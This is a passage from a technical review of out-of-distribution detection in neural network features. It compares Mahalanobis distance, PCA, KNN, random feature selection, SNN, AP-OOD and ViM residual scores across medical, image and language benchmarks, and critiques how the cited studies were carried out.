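Woodland and colleagues also split each test set at its median Dice score. On the large MRI set, this gives two groups of 176 scans and a much more precise test, with a standard error of 0.03. PCA then raised the Mahalanobis AUROC only from 0.50 to 0.54 with Swin UNETR and from 0.51 to 0.62 with nnU-Net. The Swin UNETR gain could be due to luck in choosing among eight sizes.

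So on the large MRI set, the distance finds a few extreme cases but is a poor guide to the quality of an ordinary outline. In the best PCA configurations, the correlation between distance and Dice score was −0.74 on the small MRI set, but only −0.14 and −0.20 on the large one. A clinic could still use such a detector to warn of severe failures, but not to choose the worse half of its outlines for review.

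The networks' own confidence sometimes worked better than the distances. The highest class probability, averaged over all points of the scan, gave an AUROC of 0.96 on the small MRI set and 0.72 on CT, higher than any distance in the results table. On the large MRI set, it reached only 0.57 with Swin UNETR and 0.45 with nnU-Net, compared with 0.85 and 0.96 for PCA.

### Why KNN gains less from PCA

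PCA barely improved KNN on the small MRI set. Scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.90 across the eight component counts, compared with 0.87 for raw features. Scores for the Mahalanobis distance varied much more, falling from 0.90 with two components to 0.70 with four. Later components count fully in the Mahalanobis distance but have less influence on KNN.

On the large MRI set with Swin UNETR, KNN's score rose from 0.76 on raw features to between 0.82 and 0.84 with 16 or more PCA components. Some of this gain may come from rescaling rather than from dropping dimensions. Woodland and colleagues standardised the features before PCA but mention no such step for the raw features, and rescaling alone can change KNN scores.

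The best K was often 256, the largest value tested. With 337 training scans, the 256th nearest neighbour is farther away than three quarters of the training data. At that setting, KNN measures roughly how far a scan lies from the bulk of the training set rather than from its closest neighbours. This is similar to measuring distance from the mean, but it doesn't require estimating a covariance.

### Two thousand features and a few thousand images

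Image classifiers have a milder form of the same problem, with roughly 2,000 features and 1,000 to 5,000 training images per class. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) simulated this case with 2,000 independent Gaussian features with standard deviation 1, and shifted the OOD data by a total of 8 standard deviations. They concluded that near-OOD inputs are indistinguishable from fresh ID inputs when the training sample is too small.

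Their numbers suggest that detection still works, but weakly. They measured separation as the difference between the average OOD and ID distances divided by its standard error, and got 39 with 5,000 training samples and 154 with 50,000. But they drew as many test samples as training samples, and a larger test sample shrinks the standard error, which raises this ratio even if detection doesn't improve. Converted to AUROC, the two values are about 0.71 and 0.75. The formula from the first section, corrected for an estimated covariance, predicts the same two values, and gives 0.76 if the covariance is known exactly, so more training data could add only 0.05 to the AUROC at 5,000 samples. The same shift in 10 dimensions would give an AUROC of nearly 1, so most of the loss in detection here comes from the number of dimensions.

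Estimation error dominates when the sample is smaller. In another simulation, with two classes and 1,000 training samples for each, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 0.5. The number of samples equalled the number of features, so the correction factor √(1 − d/n) was zero. The local outlier factor, which compares how densely the data lie around a point and around its neighbours, stayed above 0.8. With 10,000 samples per class, the Mahalanobis distance came close to the local outlier factor. The simulation favours the local outlier factor because the features were independent and equally variable, so ignoring the covariance did not hurt its performance.

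Maciejewski and colleagues also tested a ResNet-101 with 2,048 features, using CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data. The Euclidean distance to the closest class mean had an AUROC of 0.874. The Mahalanobis distance had 0.859 with a separate covariance for each class and 0.782 with a shared one. The shared covariance is estimated from ten times as many images, so estimation error can't explain why it did worst. The Euclidean distance may have done better because near-OOD images often differ from the ID data in the leading directions, which dominate that distance. With house numbers as OOD data, the shared covariance did better than the separate ones, at 0.911 against 0.893, but the Euclidean distance did best, at 0.930.

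## Four image benchmarks: PCA in front of three detectors

In the liver experiments, PCA helped mainly by fixing a covariance matrix estimated from far too few scans. *Comprehensive OOD Detection Improvements* (Lakkapragada, Raff and colleagues, 2024) starts from that result and tests PCA on ordinary image classifiers, which have plenty of training data. The paper applies PCA before three detectors: the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance, the relative Mahalanobis distance (which subtracts the distance to a single background Gaussian) and KNN. PCA greatly improved the class-conditional distance on two of the four datasets. It hardly changed the other two detectors, except that KNN got worse on the largest dataset.

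### The datasets and networks

The experiments used *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark that fixes the ID data, the OOD data and the trained networks so that scores from different detectors are comparable. The ID datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-200, which has 200 of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes.

| ID data | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
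| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200, ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), defines near-OOD images as those that differ from the ID data only in what they show. Far-OOD images also differ clearly in style. For CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet is near-OOD because it also contains small photographs of objects, while MNIST is far-OOD because it contains handwritten digits. For ImageNet, the near-OOD sets SSB-hard and NINCO show objects from classes that ImageNet lacks. According to *OpenOOD v1.5*, most OOD data in earlier studies would count as far-OOD, so researchers paid less attention to the harder near-OOD case.

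The networks are ResNet-18 classifiers with 512 features for the three smaller datasets and a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features for ImageNet-1K. Lakkapragada and colleagues averaged AUROC over the OOD sets in each group. On the smaller datasets, they also averaged over three separately trained networks.

### A large gain for one detector

The table shows the plain Mahalanobis distance with all features and after PCA.

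| ID data | Components kept | Near-OOD, all features | Near-OOD, PCA | Far-OOD, all features | Far-OOD, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 512 | 0.8420 | 0.8567 | 0.8972 | 0.8996 |
| CIFAR-100 | 128 of 512 | 0.5869 | 0.7368 | 0.6939 | 0.8039 |
| ImageNet-200 | 128 of 512 | 0.6193 | 0.7348 | 0.7472 | 0.8254 |
| ImageNet-1K | 512 of 2,048 | 0.5544 | 0.5378 | 0.7425 | 0.7079 |

The gain of 15 percentage points on near-OOD data for CIFAR-100 is far too large to be chance, since the three networks' scores differed by only a few tenths of a point. The 1.5-point gain on CIFAR-10 is less certain because those networks' scores had a standard deviation of more than 2 points. PCA might still have helped each network by a similar amount, but the paper doesn't report the change for each network.

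Even after PCA, the Mahalanobis distance remained the weakest of the three detectors in all eight comparisons. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-100, it reached 0.737 with PCA, while KNN and the relative distance both scored 0.80 without it. In that comparison, PCA closed about 70% of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the relative distance. On ImageNet-200, it closed 56%.

The next table shows the change in AUROC after PCA, in percentage points, for KNN and the relative distance.

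| ID data | KNN, near | KNN, far | Relative, near | Relative, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| ImageNet-200 | +0.01 | −0.16 | +0.13 | +0.55 |
| ImageNet-1K | −2.28 | −4.25 | +0.09 | +0.67 |

For KNN, PCA kept 128 components on the smaller datasets and 1,024 on ImageNet-1K, where it lowered AUROC from 0.7110 to 0.6882 on near-OOD data and from 0.9018 to 0.8593 on far-OOD data. Lakkapragada and colleagues describe some of the results for KNN and the relative distance as the best among 20 published detectors. But PCA never raised KNN's AUROC by more than a tenth of a percentage point, so it contributed very little to any record KNN result.

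PCA could still make KNN more efficient. With 128 numbers per image instead of 512, the detector stores a quarter as much data and does about a quarter of the arithmetic for each distance, with practically no loss on the three smaller datasets. The paper lists speed as a benefit but includes no timings.

### Why the detectors react differently

The explanation lies in how much weight each detector gives to the 384 trailing directions that PCA removes from a ResNet-18.

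Low-variance directions contribute three quarters of an ID image's squared distance on average in the plain Mahalanobis distance, so removing them changes the score completely. They contribute little in KNN, so removing them hardly changes the ranking of the images.

The relative distance uses only the directions that separate the class means, at most nine for CIFAR-10 and 99 for CIFAR-100. In a well-trained network these tend to be among the leading directions, so 128 components can hold them all. ImageNet-200 has up to 199 such directions, more than PCA kept, but the score still didn't fall, so the last 71 or so must have contributed very little.

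A shortage of training images can't explain the Mahalanobis gain. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images for 512 features, so the first section's correction for an estimated covariance, √(1 − d/n), is 0.995. But the network also learned from these images. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* points out that neural collapse (the shrinking of each class towards its mean) often occurs on the training set and not on the test set. Variances computed from training features would then be too small for any new image, in-distribution or not, which adds noise to the Mahalanobis distance.

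In each of the four Mahalanobis experiments, PCA kept a quarter of the features. As a rough check, the AUROC formula from the first section predicts that this helps only if the kept quarter holds more than about half of the squared shift between ID and OOD data. Detection got worse on ImageNet-1K, where the scores before and after PCA imply a share of about 35% for near-OOD data and 42% for far-OOD data. One reason may be that a thousand class means can span 999 dimensions, more than 512 components can represent.

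On CIFAR-100 the formula explains only part of the gain. Even if the 128 kept directions held the entire shift, the formula predicts that near-OOD AUROC would rise from 0.59 to about 0.67, but it rose to 0.74. The dropped directions must have hurt detection more than independent noise would. Near-OOD images may vary less than ID images along some of these directions, which would make the near-OOD images look more normal than they are. The terms from the dropped directions may also rise and fall together, as they do when feature vectors differ in length.

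KNN's loss on ImageNet-1K has two possible causes. Lakkapragada and colleagues suspect that PCA removed important dimensions. But they also ran every other step of each detector after PCA. If those steps included scaling the vectors to length 1, PCA subtracted the mean before the scaling, and that order alone can change KNN scores. Running KNN after PCA with all 2,048 components kept would have separated the two effects.

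### Unexplained component counts

Lakkapragada and colleagues don't say how they chose the number of components. They used 128 for all three detectors on the smaller datasets, but on ImageNet-1K they used 512 for the Mahalanobis distance, 1,024 for KNN and 2,048 for the relative distance. If they chose these counts by test performance, the scores are too high. They could have chosen them on the OOD validation data in *OpenOOD v1.5*, which the benchmark keeps strictly separate from its OOD test data.

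This is unlikely to account for the gains on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. They range from 8 to 15 points, and using the same number of components for three datasets and three detectors leaves little room for tuning. The numbers of components used on ImageNet-1K also don't look like they came from a full search on the test data. Keeping all 2,048 components would have reproduced the original Mahalanobis score of 0.5544, which is better than the 0.5378 with 512.

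The missing procedure matters more for anyone who wants to use the method. The results include only one component count per detector and dataset, so they don't show whether 64 or 256 would have worked as well as 128, or whether another count would have helped on ImageNet-1K.

### A gain without dropping anything

For the relative distance on ImageNet-1K, PCA kept all 2,048 components of the ResNet-50 features, so it only shifted and rotated them. This affects neither of the two distances that make up the relative score, as Linderman and colleagues also note. The AUROC should have stayed the same, but it rose from 0.7699 to 0.7708 on near-OOD data and from 0.8638 to 0.8705 on far-OOD data.

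The cause must lie in the computation. It could be rounding error. Linderman and colleagues discarded all directions with a variance below about 10⁻⁷ before computing their scores. If such directions stay in, rounding errors can affect the score, as in the liver experiments, and a rotation changes those errors. The cause could also be the choice of training images. On ImageNet, developers often estimate the covariance from a sample, such as the 200,000 random images Chen and colleagues used for their Mahalanobis baseline. Two runs with different samples would give slightly different scores.

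Whatever the cause, the AUROC moved by up to 0.7 percentage points in an experiment that dropped no dimensions. The changes for KNN and the relative distance on the smaller datasets are all smaller than that, as is the Mahalanobis gain on far-OOD data for CIFAR-10. None of these changes is therefore good evidence that dropping dimensions helped or harmed detection.

The experiment also doesn't show whether PCA can help the relative distance when there are more classes than features, because all the networks tested had fewer classes than features.

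### Convolutional networks and transformers

In November 2025, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier published a broader comparison, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They tested PCA with many detectors on versions of the convolutional network VGG-13 trained from scratch, and on a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the ID data. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 broader ones, and TinyImageNet. Each had eight OOD sets.

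Their PCA step replaces a feature vector x by

x̂ = P Pᵀ (x − μ) + μ,

where the columns of P are the m leading principal directions of the training features. The new vector still has d numbers, but it can differ from the mean only in the m directions that PCA kept. A variance threshold determined m, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tuned the settings on held-out ID images. They chose whatever best separated the network's correct classifications from its mistakes, which requires no OOD examples.

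They measured performance by AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. It summarises how often the system accepts an input and gets it wrong as the acceptance threshold varies, so lower is better. Its units aren't comparable with AUROC points. The table gives the average reduction in AUGRC after PCA and how many comparisons got better and worse. Positive reductions are improvements.

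| Detector | VGG-13 | Better / worse | Transformer | Better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | +24.1 | 50 / 14 | −3.56 | 9 / 23 |
| NNGuide | +0.16 | 63 / 33 | −0.08 | 14 / 18 |

NNGuide multiplies a score based on the classifier's outputs by a measure of similarity to the nearest training vectors. It is the method in the comparison most similar to KNN. The comparison does not include plain KNN or the relative Mahalanobis distance.

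For convolutional networks trained on small image datasets, the VGG-13 results confirm the 2024 finding that PCA helps the Mahalanobis distance a great deal and a neighbour-based score very little. They can't confirm or refute the losses on ImageNet-1K, because these PCA tests didn't use it as an ID dataset.

With the transformer, PCA made the Mahalanobis distance perform worse in most comparisons. The average loss was not statistically significant (p = 0.098), and the evidence is weaker than 32 independent comparisons would provide, because the eight OOD sets for each ID dataset share the same networks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tested a more aggressive version that projects each image onto the leading directions of its predicted class, and it made the Mahalanobis distance perform worse in 30 of the 32 comparisons.

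They attribute the difference to neural collapse. The VGG-13 features were close to collapse, so one small set of directions described all the classes well. The transformer's features were much further from it, probably because pre-training on ImageNet left many features that the new task doesn't need. An unfamiliar image may activate those features even though ID images rarely do, and PCA then discards that activation. On the transformer, scores that measure what a projection leaves out were among the best for near, intermediate and far OOD data, which supports this explanation.

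Mahalanobis++, which scales every feature vector to length 1 and keeps all dimensions, improved on the raw Mahalanobis distance more often than PCA did. Scaling beat the raw distance in 93% of the VGG-13 comparisons and 61% of the transformer ones, compared with 78% and 28% for PCA. Even on VGG-13, the Mahalanobis distance was never in the group statistically tied with the best detector when used with PCA, and rarely when used with scaling.

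## Choosing individual features: random subsets and learned masks

A principal component mixes all d features, so the network must still compute every feature even if a detector keeps only 32 components. Feature selection deletes some of the original features and leaves the others unchanged. This is simpler and requires less computation, but it loses different information than PCA does.

### What disappears with a feature

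Suppose two features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the ID data, with a correlation of 0.99. The leading principal direction is their sum, with a variance of 1.99, and the trailing one is their difference, with a variance of 0.01 (both directions scaled to length 1). If an input has the values 1 and −1, neither value is unusual, but the combination almost never occurs in ID data.

| What the detector keeps | D² of the unusual input | Average D² of ID inputs |
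|---|---|---|
| Both features | 200 | 2 |
| Either feature alone | 1 | 1 |
| Leading direction | 0 | 1 |
| Trailing direction | 200 | 1 |

Deleting either feature makes the input look ordinary. In general, the squared distance over all features is the squared distance over the kept features plus a term for how far the dropped features lie from the values that the kept ones predict. Here the first feature predicts 0.99 for the second, but the actual value is −1, and this mismatch accounts for 199 of the 200. Engineers often prune features that correlate strongly with others because they seem redundant, but doing so here would remove the mismatch that makes the input unusual.

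PCA also loses the signal if it keeps only the leading direction, but negated PCA keeps it. Selection does better than PCA when a single low-variance feature carries the signal. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 and anomalies differ only in the second, keeping the leading PCA direction drops the second feature, while picking one of the two at random keeps it half the time.

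### PaDiM: a random subset at every position

*PaDiM* (Defard, Setkov and colleagues, 2020) selects features at random to reduce the computing resources its defect detector needs. PaDiM shows where a defect is, so it needs a feature vector for each position in the image. It takes these from three layers of a network pre-trained on ImageNet. With a ResNet-18, the layers supply 64, 128 and 256 features, for a total of 448. PaDiM fits a separate Gaussian at each position across the normal training images, and scores a whole image by the largest Mahalanobis distance at any position.

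PaDiM computes a separate covariance matrix for each of thousands of positions. MVTec AD averages only 242 training images per category, fewer than the 448 features, so PaDiM adds 0.01 to every variance to make the matrices invertible. To reduce the computation, Defard and colleagues tried keeping 100 or 200 randomly chosen features, and compared this with using PCA to reduce the features to the same number.

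They used pixel-level AUROC and per-region overlap (PRO) to measure how well the scores locate defects. AUROC compares defective and sound pixels, so large defects count more. PRO gives every defective region equal weight. It averages the share of each region that the detector finds, across all regions and across false positive rates up to 30%.

| Dimensions kept out of 448 | AUROC | PRO |
|---|---|---|
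| All | 0.971 | 0.908 |
| 200, random features | 0.970 | 0.905 |
| 200, PCA | 0.957 | 0.893 |
| 100, random features | 0.967 | 0.901 |
| 100, PCA | 0.935 | 0.857 |

(The comparison in the paper gives a PRO of 0.905 for 100 random features, but its separate values for textures and objects average 0.900, and the main results have 0.901.)

Deleting 348 features at random lowered AUROC by 0.4 percentage points, while reducing them to the same number with PCA lowered it by 3.6. Like Rippel and colleagues, Defard and colleagues explain the difference by noting that the directions with the highest variance may not be the ones that distinguish defects.

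Random selection also lowered AUROC less than the formula from the first section predicts. If the signal were spread evenly over 448 independent features, 100 of them would hold 22% of the squared shift, and AUROC would fall to about 0.82. The measured AUROC was 0.967, compared with 0.971 for all 448 features. By the formula, these values require squared shifts of about 44 and 88, so the 100 features would hold about half of the total. The formula fits pixel scores only loosely, and having more features than training images hurts the full detector, so the true share is probably lower. Still, the features evidently carry much of the same information.

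The choice of features hardly affected the average over all 15 categories. Defard and colleagues repeated the selection ten times and found a standard error of at most 0.0001 in the average AUROC. That small error understates the risk for a factory that makes one product and draws one subset. In a later replication with five draws, the standard deviation of PRO within a category averaged 0.009.

### Random directions instead of random features

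That replication comes from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), who replaced the random features with random directions in *Semi-orthogonal Embedding for Efficient Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation*. They filled a 448 × 100 matrix with numbers drawn from a normal distribution, then adjusted its columns so that each had length 1 and was at right angles to the others. Multiplying a feature vector by this matrix gives 100 new numbers, each a mixture of all 448 features. PaDiM's selection is the special case in which each column selects a single feature.

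Kim and colleagues compared several ways of reducing the same ResNet-18 features to 100 dimensions on MVTec AD.

| Dimensions kept | PRO |
|---|---|
| All 448 | 0.934 |
| 100 lowest-variance directions | 0.933 |
| 100 random directions, at right angles | 0.924 |
| 100 random features | 0.912 |
| 100 highest-variance directions | 0.893 |
| 100 random directions, unadjusted | 0.886 |

Random directions beat random features by 1.2 points, and their standard deviation between draws was 0.002 rather than 0.009. They also did better on KolektorSDD2, a separate dataset of surface defects, with a pixel AUROC of 0.981 against 0.956. Kim and colleagues attribute this to redundancy among the features. If a random subset contains features that duplicate each other, some of its dimensions add no information. In two MVTec AD categories, only about 80 of the 100 variances in the random subset were above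 0.0001, compared with all 100 for the random directions.

The lowest-variance directions did best among the reductions, as in Rippel and colleagues' experiments, but they save no computation. Finding them requires decomposing the full 448 × 448 matrix at each of 4,096 positions, which took 1,465 seconds, compared with 192 seconds for 100 × 100 matrices.

Kim and colleagues' score may also come from directions in which the training images don't vary. They fitted the Gaussians to 90% of the normal images, or about 218 in an average category, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 230 of the 448 directions. If they took the lowest 100 from all 448, then in a typical category the training images didn't vary along any of those 100, and only the added constant set their weight. They prove that the lowest-variance directions give the closest approximation to the inverse covariance matrix.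 Those directions aren't necessarily the best for detection, because the approximation error depends mostly on the largest entries of the inverse, regardless of where the defects show.

The unadjusted random directions probably score 3.8 points lower than the adjusted ones because the added constant stabilises their covariance estimate far less. Their columns have a length of about 21, which multiplies all variances by about 448, while the constant stays the same. Without the constant, both versions would give identical scores, because they span the same space and a Mahalanobis distance within a space doesn't depend on the axes used to describe it. The 3.8-point gap is three times the gap between random directions and random features, so comparisons between reductions can reflect the strength of the shrinkage as much as the choice of dimensions.

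### Why a random choice can beat PCA

Suppose 50 of the 448 principal directions hold nearly all the variance. When a detector projects onto 100 random directions, those 50 leading directions all contribute to every projected value. The Mahalanobis distance separates them out again, so about 50 of the 100 dimensions describe the leading directions almost completely. The other 50 cover a random eighth of the remaining 398 directions.

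PCA with 100 components keeps the same 50 leading directions plus the next 50, so the two methods differ only in the second half of their dimensions. PCA uses the highest-variance directions that remain, while a random projection samples from the whole remaining range. If the signal grows stronger towards the trailing directions, as it does for product defects, the random sample captures more of it. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the signal lies in the leading directions, so PCA should do better than a random choice.

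The formula from the first section implies that a random subset of features is unlikely to beat the full set if the covariance estimate is good. The full set scored highest in both PaDiM and its replication, but random subsets were faster and used less memory. With 100 features from a ResNet-18, PaDiM took 0.23 seconds per image and used 0.17 GB, compared with 0.95 seconds and 3.8 GB for 550 features from a larger network.

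### Random selection as a control

Choosing a random subset of features requires no examples of anomalies, so the choice can't overfit to them unless someone draws several subsets and keeps the one that scores best on known anomalies. This makes random subsets a good control for any method meant to find the informative dimensions. If 100 selected features beat the full set of 448, the selection may have helped, or 100 dimensions may simply be easier to estimate. Comparing the selected features with random sets of the same size separates these two explanations.

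A comparison with random subsets needs several draws, since a single subset may be lucky or unlucky. With 19 random subsets, a method that is no better than random selection has one chance in 20 of beating them all, provided that nobody used the test anomalies to make the selection. This control matters most for methods that search with labelled anomalies, such as greedy selection of principal components.

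The liver experiments lacked this control. A random projection to 256 dimensions would also have given an invertible covariance matrix, so it is unclear how much of PCA's gain came from choosing the leading directions.

### Subspace Nearest Neighbor: a mask during training

PaDiM deletes features after training, without changing the network. Subspace Nearest Neighbor (SNN), proposed in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, instead restricts the features during training and then measures distances with all of them.

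An ordinary classifier computes the score of class c by multiplying each feature hᵢ(x) by a learned weight w_cᵢ and adding up all d products. SNN changes this step:

1. For each image and each class, it computes the d products w_cᵢ · hᵢ(x), which are the contributions of the features to that class.
2. It keeps the s largest contributions and sets the rest to zero. This is the mask, and it differs between classes and between images.
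3. The sum of the kept contributions is the class score. Training adjusts the network to give the correct class the highest score, using the standard cross-entropy loss.

If four features contribute 3, 1, −2 and 0.5 to the score for "dog" and s = 2, only the 3 and the 1 count, so the score is 4 instead of 2.5. The −2, which was evidence against a dog, no longer counts. The network has to recognise each class from a small number of strongly positive features.

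At test time, SNN discards the mask and detects OOD inputs by running ordinary KNN on the full feature vectors, scaled to length 1. The name is misleading, because this neighbour search doesn't use a subspace.

The main experiments used a DenseNet, a convolutional network, with 342 features. SNN kept a quarter of them, or 85, for each class score. The table gives FPR95 for KNN on the ordinary network and on the one trained with masks.

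| ID data | OOD data | Ordinary training | SNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Average of six sets | 47.2% | 31.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Average of far-OOD sets | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 58.3% | 50.1% |

The paper reports a 15.96% reduction for the first row. This figure is in percentage points and equals a third of the starting value. The standard deviation across three training runs was 1.25 points, so chance can't explain the reduction. Classification accuracy stayed at about 75%. With a ResNet-50, the reduction on CIFAR-100 was smaller, from 53.1% to 46.0%.

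The ablation on CIFAR-100 varied the share of features kept from 5% to 75%. Detection was best at 25% and clearly worse at 5%, or about 17 features, but every setting did better than KNN on the ordinary network. The best share differs between networks, since tuning gave 5% for the ResNet-50. The share and K were tuned together by measuring how well the detector recognised images of pure random noise. This needs no real OOD data, but noise is a very easy far-OOD input, so tuning on it may favour the wrong settings for harder ones.

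### How much of the gain is due to selection

SNN's results show that training with a mask produces better features, but they can't show that dropping features from the distance helps, because SNN uses all features in the distance. The paper attributes the improvement to escaping the curse of dimensionality, yet the distance has as many dimensions as before.

Several control experiments, all using CIFAR-100 and the same kind of network, help separate the effect of retraining from that of choosing relevant features.

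| Training method | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.2% | 0.853 |
| Random mask, a quarter of features kept | 42.2% | 0.850 |
| Mask keeping the least relevant quarter | 64.0% | 0.808 |
| Mask keeping the most relevant quarter (SNN) | 31.3% | 0.908 |
| Dropout | 63.0% | 0.814 |

Training with a random mask accounts for 5 points of the 16-point improvement in FPR95, and choosing the most relevant features accounts for the other 11. The random mask did not improve AUROC, so nearly all of the benefit comes from choosing features by relevance. The 5-point figure is also uncertain, because the ordinary network used K = 200 and the masked ones used K = 20.

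Dropout, a common training technique, also sets random features to zero, but it made detection much worse than ordinary training did. The two methods of randomly omitting features are rather similar, yet their results differed by 21 points, which suggests that the details of training matter a great deal. With the Mahalanobis distance, SNN lowered FPR95 from 44.6% to 34.7% on CIFAR-10, but only from 56.9% to 55.1% on CIFAR-100.

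Two missing experiments would have tested selection itself. One would compute KNN distances in the ordinary network using only the most relevant features. The other would apply the SNN network's masks when computing distances in that network. The closest available comparison is DICE, an earlier method that removes the less important weights from the last layer of a finished network. DICE had an FPR95 of 49.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 57.1% for the energy score, which uses the outputs of the full last layer. But DICE also uses the classifier's outputs rather than distances, so its gain is little evidence that selection would help KNN. SNN is currently of no use to someone who can't retrain the network, as is usually the case with large pre-trained models.

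### AP-OOD: learning the directions themselves

A detector can learn new directions instead of choosing among existing features or principal directions. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that summarise or translate text. Such a model produces one vector per token (a word or part of a word), and detectors usually average these into a single vector z before computing the Mahalanobis distance.

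The starting point is the sum over principal directions from the first section, written slightly differently:

D² = (w₁ᵀz − w₁ᵀμ)² + … + (w_dᵀz − w_dᵀμ)².

Each wⱼ is a principal direction divided by the standard deviation along it, but a distance of this form can also use other vectors, and their number m need not equal d. AP-OOD learns the vectors by gradient descent on ID text. Training makes the squared distances of ID texts small, and a second loss term, −log‖wⱼ‖², keeps the vectors from shrinking to zero.

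AP-OOD also uses the directions to replace the plain average of a text's token vectors with weighted averages. For each direction wⱼ, it weights a token with vector t in proportion to exp(β · wⱼᵀt), so tokens that point along the direction count more. This can preserve information that a plain average loses. Suppose every ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the texts have an average near zero, so the Mahalanobis distance can't separate the two groups. A direction that puts most of the weight on tokens near (1, 1) can.

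With β = 0, all tokens count equally and the formula has the same form as the Mahalanobis distance, but the learned directions differ from the principal ones. For a direction with variance v, the lowest achievable loss is 1 + log v, so with plain averaging and one vector per direction, training pushes every wⱼ towards the direction in which ID texts vary least. This would be an extreme version of negated PCA. In the experiments, which combined several vectors in each direction, β = 0 gave an average FPR95 of 58.6%, worse than the ordinary Mahalanobis distance's 39.7%.

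Most of the improvement therefore comes from the token weights. On a summarisation model trained on BBC news articles, AP-OOD had an average FPR95 of 4.7% over four OOD collections, compared with 27.8% for the best competing method. The improvement was much smaller in translation, where FPR95 fell from 80.3% to 75.3% when the detectors used the vectors of the input text.

On the summarisation task, Hofmann and colleagues also varied the number of directions from 1 to 1,024 and the number of vectors combined in each direction from 1 to 16. AUROC rose steadily with both, reaching 0.994 at the largest setting, which has 16 times as many parameters as the covariance matrix. When they kept the total at 1,024 vectors, how they divided them mattered little. AUROC was 0.986 with 1,024 directions of one vector each and 0.991 with 512 directions of two. On a small audio network with 32 features, they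 used 128 directions.

More directions helped here because each one could pick out different tokens and so add information the others lacked. In an ordinary Mahalanobis distance over 32 features, a 33rd direction could only repeat what the first 32 already measure.

Learned directions can still overfit. With few directions, many vectors in each and only 10,000 training texts, the training texts had much smaller distances than held-out ID texts. A covariance matrix estimated from too few samples produces the same gap. Hofmann and colleagues call the method unsupervised when it trains on ID text alone, but they chose β and the number of vectors per direction by AUROC, using a large collection of general web text as OOD examples.

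## Scoring what the projection discards

Most of the detectors described so far use a projection to choose the directions in which to measure distance, and ignore the rest of the feature vector. A residual detector scores the discarded part instead. It fits a subspace to the ID data, projects a new feature vector onto it, and measures the length of the remainder, called the residual. ID inputs should lie close to the subspace and so have short residuals.

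If the subspace consists of the m leading principal directions, the squared length of the residual is

‖r(x)‖² = yₘ₊₁² + yₘ₊₂² + … + y_d²,

where yᵢ is again the coordinate along direction i. Many papers call this length the reconstruction error, because it is the error that remains after rebuilding the vector from its m kept coordinates. The partial Mahalanobis distance over the trailing directions uses the same terms but divides each one by its variance λᵢ.

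### A point that looks normal inside the subspace

Suppose the ID data have mean zero and standard deviations of 10, 5 and 0.1 along three principal directions, and a new input lies at (8, 3, 2). A Mahalanobis detector that keeps the two leading directions computes D² = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, which is below the ID average of 2, so the input looks normal. But its residual has length 2, compared with about 0.1 for a typical ID input.

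The number of dimensions m now determines which variation the detector ignores and which it scores. The table shows the results for the same input at different values of m.

| m | Typical residual of ID inputs | Residual of (8, 3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

If m is too small, the residual includes ordinary ID variation. The residual length isn't divided by the variances, so this variation outweighs the small deviation that matters, and the input looks more normal than average. If m is too large, the subspace contains the deviation and the residual misses it. With hundreds of features the change is more gradual, but m = 0 still gives the Euclidean distance from the mean, and m = d still gives zero for every input.

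Even with the right m, a residual detector misses anomalies that lie inside the subspace. The point (40, 0, 0) is four standard deviations from the mean, but its residual is zero.

### ViM: adding the residual to the classifier's outputs

Researchers call the class scores from a classifier's last layer logits. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, at least 1,048 directions of the feature space have no effect on the logits, so a detector that uses only the logits can't react to anything that happens there. The residual has the opposite weakness, since it contains no information about which class an input resembles. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combined the two as follows:

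1. Move the origin of the feature space to the point where the logits are zero, or as close to zero as possible.
2. Find the m leading directions of the training vectors as seen from this origin, and compute the length of the new input's residual.
3. Multiply the length by a constant α, chosen so that the result is on average as large as the highest logit of a training image.
4. Treat the result as the logit of an additional "unknown" class, and use the probability of that class as the OOD score.

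This ranks inputs in the same order as

α‖r(x)‖ − log(e^{l₁} + … + e^{l_C}),

where l₁ to l_C are the logits of the C known classes. The logarithm is the quantity behind the energy score, so ViM is a weighted residual plus an existing detector.

Wang and colleagues recommend m = 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and m = 512 for smaller ones. They also call the number of classes a natural choice for m, and suggest between a third and two thirds of d when there may be fewer features than classes. Setting m = 512 leaves no residual for a network with exactly 512 features, such as the ResNet-18 used in many CIFAR experiments. *In or Out?* (2023) therefore uses m = d/2 for networks with fewer than 768 features.

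The table gives AUROC for BiT, a large ResNet variant trained on ImageNet, with m = 1,000.

| OOD data | Average residual length | Residual | Energy | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
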